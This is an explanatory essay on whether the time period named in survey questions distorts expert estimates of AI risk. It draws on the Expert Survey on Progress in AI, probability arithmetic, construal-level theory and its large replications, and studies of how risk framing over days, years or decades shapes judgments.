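# Does the time horizon of a question distort expert judgments about AI risk?

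## What counts as a distortion caused by the time horizon

Much of what we know about expert opinion on AI risk comes from surveys and forecasting panels that ask for numerical estimates about future events. Each estimate applies to a period, called the question's time horizon, which may be two years, a decade, a century, or unspecified. Answers should change with the horizon, since more can happen in a century than in two years, but they also change with how the question expresses the horizon.

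The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and colleagues run among authors at leading AI venues, is a clear example. It asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 round. A random half of the respondents estimated how likely HLMI was by certain years, and the rest estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach certain probabilities. Both groups were asked about the same technology, and the random split made them similar on average. Yet the 50% point was 34 years away for respondents who estimated probabilities and 17 years away for those who estimated years.

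The same researchers also answered questions about extinction and other bad outcomes, which, unlike HLMI, are harms in themselves. To tell whether the time horizon distorted these answers, we first need to know which changes in an answer are mistakes.

AI researchers also use "time horizon" to describe how hard a task an AI system can manage, which is unrelated to the period a survey question covers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a running set of these measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. For an agent built on GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

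### Four things that can change with the period

Suppose one researcher estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another estimates it by 2126. Their estimates may differ because the events differ, or because the researchers picture different things, care differently about near and far harms, or use the answer scale differently.

A catastrophe by 2126 could happen before or after 2030, so a careful person should give it a different probability from a catastrophe by 2030. But it is sometimes hard to tell whether two questions concern the same event. ESPAI respondents also dated the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116 and of HLMI by 2047, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues call the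 gap surprising and do not settle its cause. If both questions refer to one event, wording produced the difference. But respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than that, and the two questions had different lead-ins. Calling the gap a distortion assumes that both questions refer to the same event.

It is harder to say when a change in the respondent's mental picture counts as a distortion. "By 2030" may bring to mind deepfakes and today's chatbots, while "by 2126" may bring to mind machines that nobody has built. Construal-level theory, which is widely used in psychology, holds that people think more abstractly about things that feel distant. The change in picture is harmless if it reflects a real change in the technology, but it causes error if it makes the respondent overlook part of the event. For example, someone who thinks only of remote superintelligence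 when answering for 2126, and forgets that a catastrophe in 2029 would also count, will give a lower estimate than their own beliefs imply.

Caring less about a harm because it comes later, which economists call temporal discounting, concerns how much the harm matters rather than how likely it is. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, keeps the two separate and weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*). Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in each of two decades, but would pay twice as much to prevent the earlier one, could be challenged on ethical grounds but has made no mistake about probability.

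Many survey questions mix beliefs about what will happen with judgments about how much it matters. ESPAI respondents rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may get such a rating because it seems especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their data cannot separate these explanations. If concern ratings fell when the same question covered a century, we couldn't tell whether the longer horizon had changed respondents' beliefs or their valuations.

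The answer scale can also distort judgments, because people have to turn a vague sense of risk into a figure, and the form of the question affects how they do it. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme case, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of almost a million. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other improbable events. Differences in views about AI cannot explain a gap that large. The distortion is likely to be worst for short horizons, because they involve smaller probabilities, which people find hardest to judge.

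Experts should give a different answer when a change in the time horizon changes the event they are asked about. A difference in how much they value the outcome isn't an error of belief either. The distortions come from how experts picture the event and how they use the answer scale.

### The arithmetic of a longer period

Two quantities determine how much an answer should change with the period. The cumulative probability of an event, P(T), is the chance that it has happened by the end of year T. P(T) cannot fall as T increases, because whatever has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2100. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

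If the hazard rate stays the same every year, the link between them is short. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The event happens in all the remaining cases, so

P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard of 1% a year gives a cumulative probability of 9.6% over 10 years, 39.5% over 50 years and 63.4% over 100 years. Multiplying 1% by 100 years would give 100%, which is wrong because it counts the event again in futures where it has already occurred.

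People are bad at converting a probability from one time horizon to another by intuition. *Cognitive Biases*, a page from a forecasting course, calculates that a 15% chance of an earthquake in the next month implies an 86% chance over the year, assuming that the months are independent. Many people's direct guess for the year is far from the figure that their own monthly guess implies. People also make mistakes when converting from a longer period to a shorter one, such as dividing a 50% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years by ten to get 5% a year. Eric Lawrence, in a note on the political science site Good Authority, shows that the yearly chance of no attack has to be 0.933, since 0.933 to the tenth power is one half. The annual risk is therefore 6.7%, a third higher than the 5% estimate.

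Now take an expert who answers 5% for a catastrophe "within 10 years" and 5% again for "within 100 years". Each number looks reasonable by itself. Together they leave nothing for the years in between. The chance that the event happens between year 10 and year 100, if it has not happened by year 10, is

(P(100) − P(10)) / (1 − P(10)) = (0.05 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0

An expert who gives a 5% risk for both the next ten years and the next hundred implies that the last 90 years carry no risk. Few people would accept that. If the annual risk were constant, 5% over ten years would imply about 40% over a hundred, and 5% over a hundred years would imply about 0.5% over ten.

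Experts need not assume a constant hazard, and for AI that would be a strange assumption. The yearly risk might rise as systems become more capable, or fall once people have learned to control them. Someone who answers 5% for ten years and 8% for a hundred is therefore coherent. The answers imply a risk of about 0.5% a year in the first decade and about 0.04% a year afterwards, about a fourteenth as much. A person who expects one dangerous transition followed by long stability could defend that. The formula is useful for calculating these implied risks, so that one can ask the expert whether they intended them.

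A disaster that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100, so its probability by 2030 cannot be higher than its probability by 2100. If a panel gives 2% for the earlier date and 10% for the later one, the difference is often misread as complacency about the present or a taste for distant drama, but it shows neither. (For survival the order reverses, since a person's chance of being alive in ten years cannot exceed the chance of being alive in one.) A bias could only lie in the size of the difference, or in a difference that goes the wrong way.

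### Two tests

A distortion caused by the time horizon can show up as answers that contradict one another or that later turn out wrong in a consistent direction.

Checking for contradictions tests coherence, meaning whether a person's or group's answers agree with each other and with the rules of probability. On nested questions, a group contradicts itself if it gives a higher probability to "by 2030" than to "by 2100", whatever the future brings. Equivalent questions can also reveal contradictions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), explain why answers to the two ESPAI wordings should agree. An ideal forecaster has a single curve of cumulative probability over time. Respondents give probabilities for fixed years under one wording and years for fixed probabilities under the other, so an ideal forecaster's answers to both would lie on the same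 curve. Respondents to the 2016 survey did not treat the wordings as equivalent on any of the prediction questions.

This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that leaves the logical content of the question the same. The term goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, who asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. A second group read the same option as "400 people will die", and 22% chose it. The problem stated all the probabilities, so the wording changed how the students valued the outcomes. In ESPAI, the wording changed the probabilities that respondents gave. Evidence for one kind of framing effect is not automatically evidence for the other.

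A failed coherence test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The 17-year and 34-year figures cannot both describe the same group's beliefs. The 2017 paper found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which wording is more accurate, and it averaged the results of the two.

Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate. One who assumes a 1% yearly hazard and applies the formula correctly will be coherent at every horizon, but badly wrong if the true hazard is a hundredth of that. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, defended coherence as a fallback for rare events whose probabilities nobody can score. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, he gave an example of incoherence in which someone assigns the same probability to being paralysed in a car accident in the next week as in the next year. The political scientist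 Robert Axelrod objected that such a judge "could still be pretty good", and questioned whether nudging people toward coherence would improve their forecasts.

The evidence partly supports both of them. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that most studies find only a loose link between how coherent people are and how well their judgments match the facts. But it also describes experiments in which people did coherence tasks before forecasting. Giving more weight to the coherent forecasters made the combined forecast more accurate, in some cases by more than 30%. So coherence is useful, but Axelrod was right that a judge can lack some of it and still be useful.

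The other test compares forecasts with outcomes. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% occurs. A horizon effect would appear as calibration that changes with the length of the period. For example, if events rated at 10% within one year happened 10% of the time, but events rated at 10% within ten years happened 30% of the time, the forecasts would have a systematic error tied to the horizon. Lower accuracy at long range would not be enough to show a bias, because the distant future is harder for everyone to predict and the errors may scatter evenly in both directions. A single surprise would not be enough either, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

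This test mostly can't be applied to the gravest AI risks. Forecasts for 2100 will resolve too late to help anyone now, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored because no one would be alive to score it. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on coherence, and on calibration where shorter forecasts have already resolved.

### Comparing groups and comparing one person's answers

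Researchers can look for contradictions between groups or within one person's answers, and the two kinds mean different things. In ESPAI, each respondent saw only one wording, so the contradiction is between two random halves of the respondents, which should have agreed apart from chance. This design can detect effects that would disappear if people saw both wordings and made their answers consistent, but it cannot show how many respondents the wording affected.

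In a within-person test, everyone answers both questions. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, participants judged the likelihood of ten events, such as dying in a terrorist attack, once for the next year and once for the next five years. The two estimates for an event counted as correct if the one-year figure was no higher than the five-year figure. This rule is lenient, since the expert who says 5% for both ten years and a hundred years would pass.

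Delavande, Lee and Menon (2017), in *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, used both designs in one survey of 467 people aged 45 and over in India. Respondents expressed probabilities by putting up to ten beans on a plate. In a practice question, 21% gave a higher chance of going to the market within two days than within two weeks. Interviewers then explained that a longer period leaves more opportunities and asked again, and only 20 of the 447 people who had answered still made the error. Most of the incoherence seems to have come from unfamiliarity with the task, not from a settled belief about the future.

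Question wording had a different kind of effect in the same survey. A random half of the respondents estimated their chance of being alive in one, five and ten years, while the others estimated their chance of dying within those periods. At ten years, the average chance of being alive was 11 percentage points higher with the survival wording than with the mortality wording. When Delavande and colleagues controlled for other characteristics of the respondents, the effect remained only at ten years. They suggest that people are more uncertain about the longer period, which would allow the wording to influence their answers more.

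## Does distance in time make thinking more abstract?

Experts are likely to picture 2126 more vaguely than 2030 because they know less about it. Construal-level theory claims that distance in time also makes thinking more abstract by itself. If that is right, a long horizon would change experts' judgments about AI independently of any facts about AI. Hundreds of experiments have tested the theory, and for a long time most of them seemed to support it, but the evidence now looks much weaker.

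### The theory and its first experiment

Psychologists use the word "construal" for the way a person represents something in the mind. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) defines psychological distance as distance from the self in the here and now. This can be distance in time, in space, in social terms (a stranger is further away than a friend) or in likelihood. The further something is from direct experience, the more abstractly people construe it.

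*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The point of the wedding will be the same in a year, but the details may change, so it makes sense to concentrate on what is least likely to change.

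The theory can explain a distorted answer about AI risk only if three things happen in order. First, a later date must make the event feel further away. Second, that feeling must make the expert think more abstractly, which psychologists call the direct effect of distance. Third, the more abstract thinking must change the expert's answer, which they call a downstream effect.

Research on the direct effect began with Study 1 of a 1998 paper by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either "tomorrow" or "next year". For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description and an abstract one. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The items came from the Behavior Identification Form, a 25-item questionnaire from the 1980s. Each person's score was the number of abstract descriptions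 they chose.

People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than people who imagined tomorrow. The difference was d = 0.92, where d is the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would outscore a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time. With only 32 participants, the estimate was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18, just under the 0.2 conventionally considered small, to 1.66.

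### From abstraction to judgments of risk

Researchers also linked abstraction to judgments that matter more to a risk survey than a preference for "securing the house," and those links made the theory influential.

Distance in time may lead people to give more weight to how desirable something is and less to how feasible it is. *More Expensive, More Attractive?*, a paper on gift-giving, summarizes an example in which the further in the future a restaurant meal was, the more its appeal depended on the quality of the food and the less on how convenient the restaurant was to reach. By analogy, someone judging a distant AI catastrophe might focus on how terrible it would be and neglect the practical steps that would have to come first.

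Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope extended the theory to moral judgment in 2008. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract, while excuses and circumstances are concrete, so principles should count for more at a distance. In one experiment, participants read about acts such as siblings having sex once, with contraception and by mutual agreement, and imagined them happening either tomorrow or in a year. They judged the distant acts more harshly. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* recounts another result from the 2008 paper, in which participants described the distant act of cleaning a house with an old flag as "desecrating a national symbol" more than as "cutting a flag into rags". If experts reacted the same way, a long horizon would make their answers depend more on questions of principle, such as whether humans should ever give up control to machines,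 and less on the circumstances of a particular case.

Distance in time may also distort judgment by changing how confident people are. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006) studied how people predict near and distant outcomes, including their own performance on a task, and found that distance affected the predictions. According to the theory, people who predict the distant future rely on a general idea of how things work and leave out details that could upset it. They can therefore feel surer about a distant outcome than a near one, even though the distant one is harder to predict.

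Wakslak and Trope (2009) make the claim closest to a forecasting question. They reported that people who had been thinking abstractly gave events lower probabilities than people who had been thinking concretely. This fits the theory, which treats unlikelihood as a form of distance. However, the experiments changed how abstractly people thought without changing the date of the event, so they bear on time horizons only if a later date makes people think more abstractly.

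Even if all these effects are real, they don't give a clear prediction about how people judge AI risk. Abstraction should lower the stated probability of a distant catastrophe, but it should also give more weight to how bad the catastrophe would be. A rating of "concern" mixes the two, so it could move either way as the horizon lengthens. The theory could then fit almost any result after the fact, so it is important to check each step separately.

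### Hanson's near and far modes

The economist Robin Hanson brought these ideas to people who think about future technology. In essays on his blog, Overcoming Bias, from 2008 onward, he called the two styles of thought "near" and "far" mode. In near mode, people think about concrete, practical details, while in far mode they rely on broad categories, simple theories and ideals. Hanson argued that thinking about the distant future puts people in far mode almost automatically, so they should expect their visions of future technology to be too tidy and too moralized, and should distrust the confidence that comes with them.

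Hanson also offered an evolutionary explanation. Holding an opinion about a remote matter rarely has practical consequences for a person, but it does affect what others think of them. In his view, far mode is therefore adapted to making a good impression, and near mode to making good decisions.

Much of this goes beyond what the laboratory studies tested. Participants in the core experiments imagined painting a room or brushing their teeth next year, and Hanson applied the results to technologies that might be decades or centuries away. The evolutionary story is a hypothesis about why the two modes exist, and a questionnaire about actions such as locking a door can't confirm it. Explaining the split between near-term and long-term camps in AI research the same way would be a further extrapolation.

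One part of Hanson's argument concerns incentives, and it could hold even if distance in time did not make thinking more abstract. A forecaster who gives a number for 2100 will probably never be judged on its accuracy, and so has less reason to be careful than someone forecasting next year.

### Early doubts about the evidence

In 2015, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined the existing experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood report in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* that it covered 310 estimates of the direct effect from 125 studies. The average effect for distance in time was about d = 0.50. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful experiments and failed ones go unpublished. Ledgerwood was an author of both papers, and she and her coauthors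 concede in the later one that the 2015 figure was probably too high.

Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with newer methods of correcting for this bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected direct effect was close to zero. The reanalysis also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced. Small experiments often miss a real effect by chance, so many of these should have found none. Still, the corrected figure isn't decisive, and only new data could settle the question. Sánchez and colleagues warn that small changes in the assumptions behind such corrections can produce large changes in the result.

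The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, then collected their own data from 485 students at the University of California, Davis. Participants thought about their lives either one day or one year later. To help them do this, the researchers had them identify the exact date and spend a full minute imagining it. Participants then completed all 25 items of the Behavior Identification Form. They chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions when thinking about next year and 12.6 when thinking about tomorrow, a difference of d = 0.28. This supports the theory, but the effect was less than a third the size of the original.

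Other replication attempts went worse. An unpublished 2009 experiment by Yoav Bar-Anan, with 897 people, found a small effect opposite to the predicted direction. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) closely replicated two experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 people where the originals had 20 and 34, and neither replication found that unlikely events led to more abstract thinking. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a psychology conference, reported the broadest test, which repeated 20 randomly chosen published construal-level studies with samples two and a half times as large, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The random selection makes it hard to blame the result on a poor choice of studies.

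### The reversal of the morality effect

Some researchers found the opposite of the claim about moral values. In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) tried to build on the 2008 findings by directly changing how abstractly people thought. They had 34 students at Northwestern University think about improving their health. Half repeatedly answered why they would do it, which leads to more abstract thoughts, and the rest repeatedly answered how, which leads to more concrete ones. Everyone then judged four moral transgressions, and the students who had thought concretely judged them more harshly.

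Three more experiments had similar results. In one, students rated virtuous behavior more favorably after thinking concretely. Gong and Medin then repeated one of the original studies with 36 students, using a translation of the original materials. The students condemned acts set "tomorrow" more severely than acts set "a year from now", again contradicting the 2008 result.

To try to resolve the conflict, Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tested students in Belgrade and pooled the data with those from the earlier laboratories. Distance in time made no difference to how people judged transgressions, either among the 116 Belgrade participants or in the pooled sample of 210. It also made no difference to ratings of virtuous acts. Social distance had the effect the theory predicts: people judged acts more harshly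 from another person's viewpoint than from their own. But when the researchers directly changed how abstractly people thought, concrete thinking again produced harsher judgments.

Gong and Medin suggest two possible explanations for the conflict. Israeli and American participants may treat mitigating details differently, and concrete descriptions may provoke stronger reactions because they are easier to picture. They also mention a 2009 study by other researchers that agreed with the original finding about time, so distance may affect some moral judgments under some conditions. But if abstraction makes moral judgments less severe, as several of these experiments found, it cannot also be the reason that distance makes them harsher. These findings don't justify assuming that a longer time horizon makes experts more moralistic about AI.

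### The 2026 replication

Calderon and colleagues ran the largest test of the direct effect. Seventy-eight laboratories collected usable data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions between July 2023 and October 2024. The team wrote and registered its main analysis code before collecting data, which left little room to choose an analysis afterwards for the result it gave. The participants' average age was 21.6, and 69% were women.

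The researchers first tested whether five existing measures of abstraction worked on a computer. When people were told directly to think abstractly or concretely, only scores on the Behavior Identification Form shifted as expected, and the shift was large (d = 1.42). If distance then had no effect on those scores, it would be hard to argue that the form couldn't detect abstraction.

Each participant took part in one of four experiments:

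- For time, 2,941 people repeated the 1998 study and imagined the 19 activities either tomorrow or next year.
- For space, 2,973 people imagined activities in a new home either just outside their own city or in a distant part of their country, following a 2006 study by Fujita and colleagues.
- For social distance, 2,926 people imagined someone else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, 26, who shared her interests, or about Paul, 44, who shared none of them.
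- For likelihood, 2,936 people imagined helping a friend move, when the friend had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting the job that required the move.

In the experiment on time, the "next year" group chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions and the "tomorrow" group chose 9.09. The effect size was d = 0.08 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original study. A random person from the "next year" group would outscore a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time. Five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and another five showed one in the opposite direction.

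The effects of space (0.04) and likelihood (0.03) were indistinguishable from zero. An experiment of this size had less than one chance in ten thousand of missing an effect of 0.2. Detecting an effect of 0.08 with 80% reliability would take 4,927 people, but the typical earlier experiment on the direct effect had 70. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a blog post by a critic of the theory, predicted before data collection began that the effect would be below 0.2.

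A later date did very little to make people choose more abstract descriptions, even though it felt further away. When the researchers had participants from the other experiments rate how far away "tomorrow" and "next year" felt, the difference was large (d = 0.98).

Social distance had an unexpected effect of −0.27, meaning that people described the dissimilar stranger more concretely than the similar one. The reason was a flaw in the questionnaire, in which many of the abstract options are also more flattering. For example, "resisting temptation" can be described abstractly as "showing moral courage" or concretely as "saying 'no'". Separate groups of raters judged the abstract options to be more positive by about 0.7 standard deviations. Participants apparently gave the nicer descriptions to the person who resembled them. When the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the descriptions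 sounded, the social effect disappeared (0.006).

For descriptions that sounded equally positive, the same correction raised the estimated effect of distance in time to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. This makes a small true effect more believable than the main estimate does, but 0.12 is still only about an eighth of the original effect.

The table lists experiments that varied a future date and measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form. It includes two smaller experiments, one by Kane and colleagues and one by Darwent, that Sánchez and colleagues cite.

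| Experiment | People | Effect of a later date (d or a close equivalent) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Liberman and Trope, 1998 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.18 to 1.66 |
| Kane and colleagues, 2012 | about 38 | 0.32 | −0.30 to 0.95 |
| Darwent, 2012 | 150 | 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Bar-Anan, 2009 | 897 | −0.18 | −0.32 to −0.05 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |

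The effect was largest in the smallest experiment. Of the two largest experiments, one had a tiny effect and the other had an effect in the opposite direction. Publication bias would produce this pattern, since a small study's result is statistically significant only if the effect it measures is large.

### Objections to the replication

Supporters of the theory have not accepted the result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, lists several faults in the study. Many participants were inattentive, and some did not take the study in their native language. Some translations lost the original meaning. The manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or confounded with valence, and the checks on them did not test the manipulations that participants had received. The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new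 replication, both of which found an effect of distance in time.

The replicators do not seem to have published a reply, but their original report bears on several of these points. Inattention was common. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of participants could not correctly say when the activities would take place. Excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero. If inattention had hidden a large effect, the estimate should have risen.

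The complaint about translations is also hard to reconcile with the data. If bad translations had ruined the study, the effect should have appeared in some languages but not in others. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that country or language mattered, and the results varied between laboratories no more than would be expected by chance.

The criticism that the manipulation was weak is more persuasive. Participants in the replication only read the words "next year" or "tomorrow". The California students, who had to find the date and imagine it for a minute, showed a larger effect. The replicators found no relationship between how great the distance felt in a laboratory and the size of its effect. But every laboratory used the same brief instruction, so this can't show what a more vivid one would do. The two confidence intervals overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so a true effect in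 that range would be compatible with both studies.

For AI surveys, though, experiments that mention the date only briefly may be the more relevant test. A survey question usually gives a date in a few words, without asking respondents to spend a minute picturing life in 2100. But 2100 is much further away than next year, so the effect could be stronger at that range.

Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises concerns about design and measurement, but its main objection is to treating a replication as a pass-or-fail verdict on a theory. It favors revising theories openly as evidence accumulates. That is reasonable advice, and a revised theory might state when distance matters. Until someone provides and tests such a version, survey designers can't use the theory to predict which horizons will distort judgments.

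### What remains for questions about AI risk

Calderon and colleagues tested only the direct effect of distance on abstraction, not whether distance changes confidence, moral judgment or estimates of probability, so a longer horizon might still affect all three. But they ask how an effect on abstraction as small as theirs could produce the much larger downstream effects in earlier studies. Either those effects are exaggerated as well, or something other than abstraction causes them. The same doubt applies when researchers use construal to explain why a risk "every day" feels different from a risk "every year", though the difference itself could be real.

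The Behavior Identification Form also covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. It measures whether people think about why or how they do something. In the theory, distance also leads people to use broader categories, which could matter more for AI. An expert who thinks of "AI catastrophe" as a single category may give a different probability from one who considers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control separately. A null result on the form, which uses everyday actions such as locking a door, is weak evidence about whether distance broadens the categories experts use.

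None of the participants took part as AI experts, and most were students imagining ordinary chores, so these experiments don't show how expertise changes the effect. Specialists have more detail to draw on, which might protect them from vague thinking about the future. But they also know today's systems intimately and have no such knowledge of systems in 2100, which might widen the difference between how they think about the near and distant future.

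The theory also doesn't easily explain the gap between answers to the two wordings in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, because neither wording presented the technology as further off.

Researchers could test directly whether a more distant date makes experts think more abstractly. They could randomly assign AI specialists to estimate a risk by 2030 or by 2100, then ask them to describe the scenario they had in mind. Gong and Medin used a similar measure when they scored how abstract participants' language was in recalling a story. If the descriptions for 2100 were no more abstract than those for 2030, abstraction could not explain a difference in the estimates. If they were more abstract, researchers would still need to find out whether the abstraction had changed the estimates or merely reflected how little anyone knows about AI in 2100.

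## How the stated time period changes judgments of a risk

The period named in a statement about risk can change how people judge the risk, even if distance in time does little to make thinking abstract. Cancer kills about 100 Australians a day, or 36,500 a year. Both figures give the same death rate, so they should cause the same worry. Psychologists have tested whether equivalent figures like these do, mostly with health risks and floods.

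### Every day or every year

Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, used construal-level theory to predict that a danger would seem closer and more concrete when described as striking "every day" rather than "every year". In their first study, 46 undergraduates read an article about mononucleosis, a viral infection. Some read that "a significant number of people" catch it every day, and the others read that this many catch it every year. All of them then estimated their own chance of catching it on a scale from 0 to 100. A second study, with 64 students, used radiation from mobile phones, and a third, with 153, used heart disease.

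| What the students read about | Average estimate of own risk, "every day" | Average estimate of own risk, "every year" |
|---|---:|---:|
| People catching mononucleosis | 22.0 | 4.9 |
| People exposed to phone radiation | 67.9 | 25.6 |
| People succumbing to heart disease | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| People averting heart disease | 33.6 | 41.6 |

Changing one word made a large difference. The last row shows that the effect reversed when students read about people avoiding the disease. Chandran and Menon took this as support for their explanation, since the daily wording should make good news feel closer as well as bad. Students in the third study also rated the daily messages as nearer in time and easier to picture. Some of these students read "tomorrow" or "a year from now" instead of "every day" or "every year", and their estimates followed the same pattern.

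However, the wording may also have changed what students thought the facts were. A significant number of people every day is many more people over time than a significant number every year. When Chandran and Menon asked participants what they had understood by this vague phrase, those who had read "every day" reasonably inferred that a larger proportion of people was at risk. This inference would also explain the reversal, because heart disease is less of a threat if many people avert it every day. Chandran and Menon say that two further studies, which gave equivalent numbers, found the same basic effect, but they do not report the results.

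### The pull of larger numbers

Once a statement includes exact numbers, another bias could work in the opposite direction. People tend to judge an unlikely event as more likely when they read that its chance is 20 in 100 than when they read 2 in 10. This effect, called the ratio bias, seems to arise because people look at the first number and adjust too little for the second. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high.

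A yearly death toll is 365 times the daily one, so the ratio bias should make the yearly figure more frightening. Bonner and Newell (2008) tested this against Chandran and Menon's prediction in *How to make a risk seem riskier*. They had 48 students in Sydney rate the risk that 11 causes of death posed to the average Australian, from 0 ("no risk at all") to 25 ("highest possible risk"). Each student rated all the causes twice, about a week apart, once when shown deaths per day and once when shown deaths per year.

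Ratings were higher with yearly figures, which are larger numbers, than with daily ones. The averages were 14.5 and 13.2, and the yearly rating was higher for every cause. The difference was only half a point for cancer but more than three points for motor accidents (6 deaths a day or 2,200 a year). Emphasizing either the number or the time period, by putting it first in bold and underlined, made no difference.

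The average does not describe every student, though. Thirty gave higher ratings to the yearly figures, and 18 to the daily ones. Bonner and Newell found more strong individual differences in both directions than chance would produce. They suggest that students less comfortable with numbers may have relied on the words "day" and "year" instead, but did not measure numeracy.

Bonner and Newell explain the conflict with the earlier study by pointing out that Chandran and Menon gave no numbers. Readers told only "a significant number" had to use the time period to judge how common the danger was, whereas readers given a precise death toll could rely on that instead. This explanation seems right, but the studies differed in other ways too. Chandran and Menon's students estimated their own risk as a probability, while Bonner and Newell's participants rated how risky something was for an average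 person. In the mononucleosis study, the wording had much less effect on estimates for the average undergraduate (25.9 against 21.3) than on students' estimates for themselves. So there is no general rule that shorter periods make a risk seem larger, or that longer ones do.

### Small risks that add up

Changing the period can also change the probability that people read. If a house has a constant 1% chance of flooding each year, its chance of flooding at least once during a typical 30-year American mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Homeowners who read "1% a year" could calculate the 30-year figure themselves, but few will.

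People also tend to ignore a probability if it is small enough. *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a farm management game in which players could insure against several natural hazards. Each hazard had the same premium and the same average loss. Yet 73% of players insured against a hazard with a 25% chance of a small loss, while only 33% insured against one with a 0.2% chance of losing the farm.

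The researchers thought this could explain why so few drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so on any one trip the belt would almost certainly not be needed. But over the roughly 40,000 trips an average American would make in fifty years of driving, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury about 33%.

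Slovic and colleagues split 79 people into two groups and gave one the single-trip probabilities and the other the lifetime probabilities. In the single-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to use them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. But the researchers also told the single-trip group that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that wearing them was "quite important", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the period from the effect of the argument. Nobody checked whether the participants later wore seat belts.

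Later studies of floods avoid some of these problems. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found in two studies that people perceived more danger when flood information covered a longer period, such as 30 years, than when it covered one year. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether a longer period also changes what people do when money is at stake. In their first experiment, 1,076 people repeatedly chose between losing $0.45 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. One in every hundred would play for real money. Half read that the gamble had a 1% chance of a loss per play, and the rest read that it had a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 plays.

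In the first round, about 58% of the people who saw the 1% figure chose the certain loss, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those who saw the 26% figure. When the researchers presented the same choice as flood insurance to another 2,076 people, the difference was 15 points. It lasted through 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a loss had occurred.

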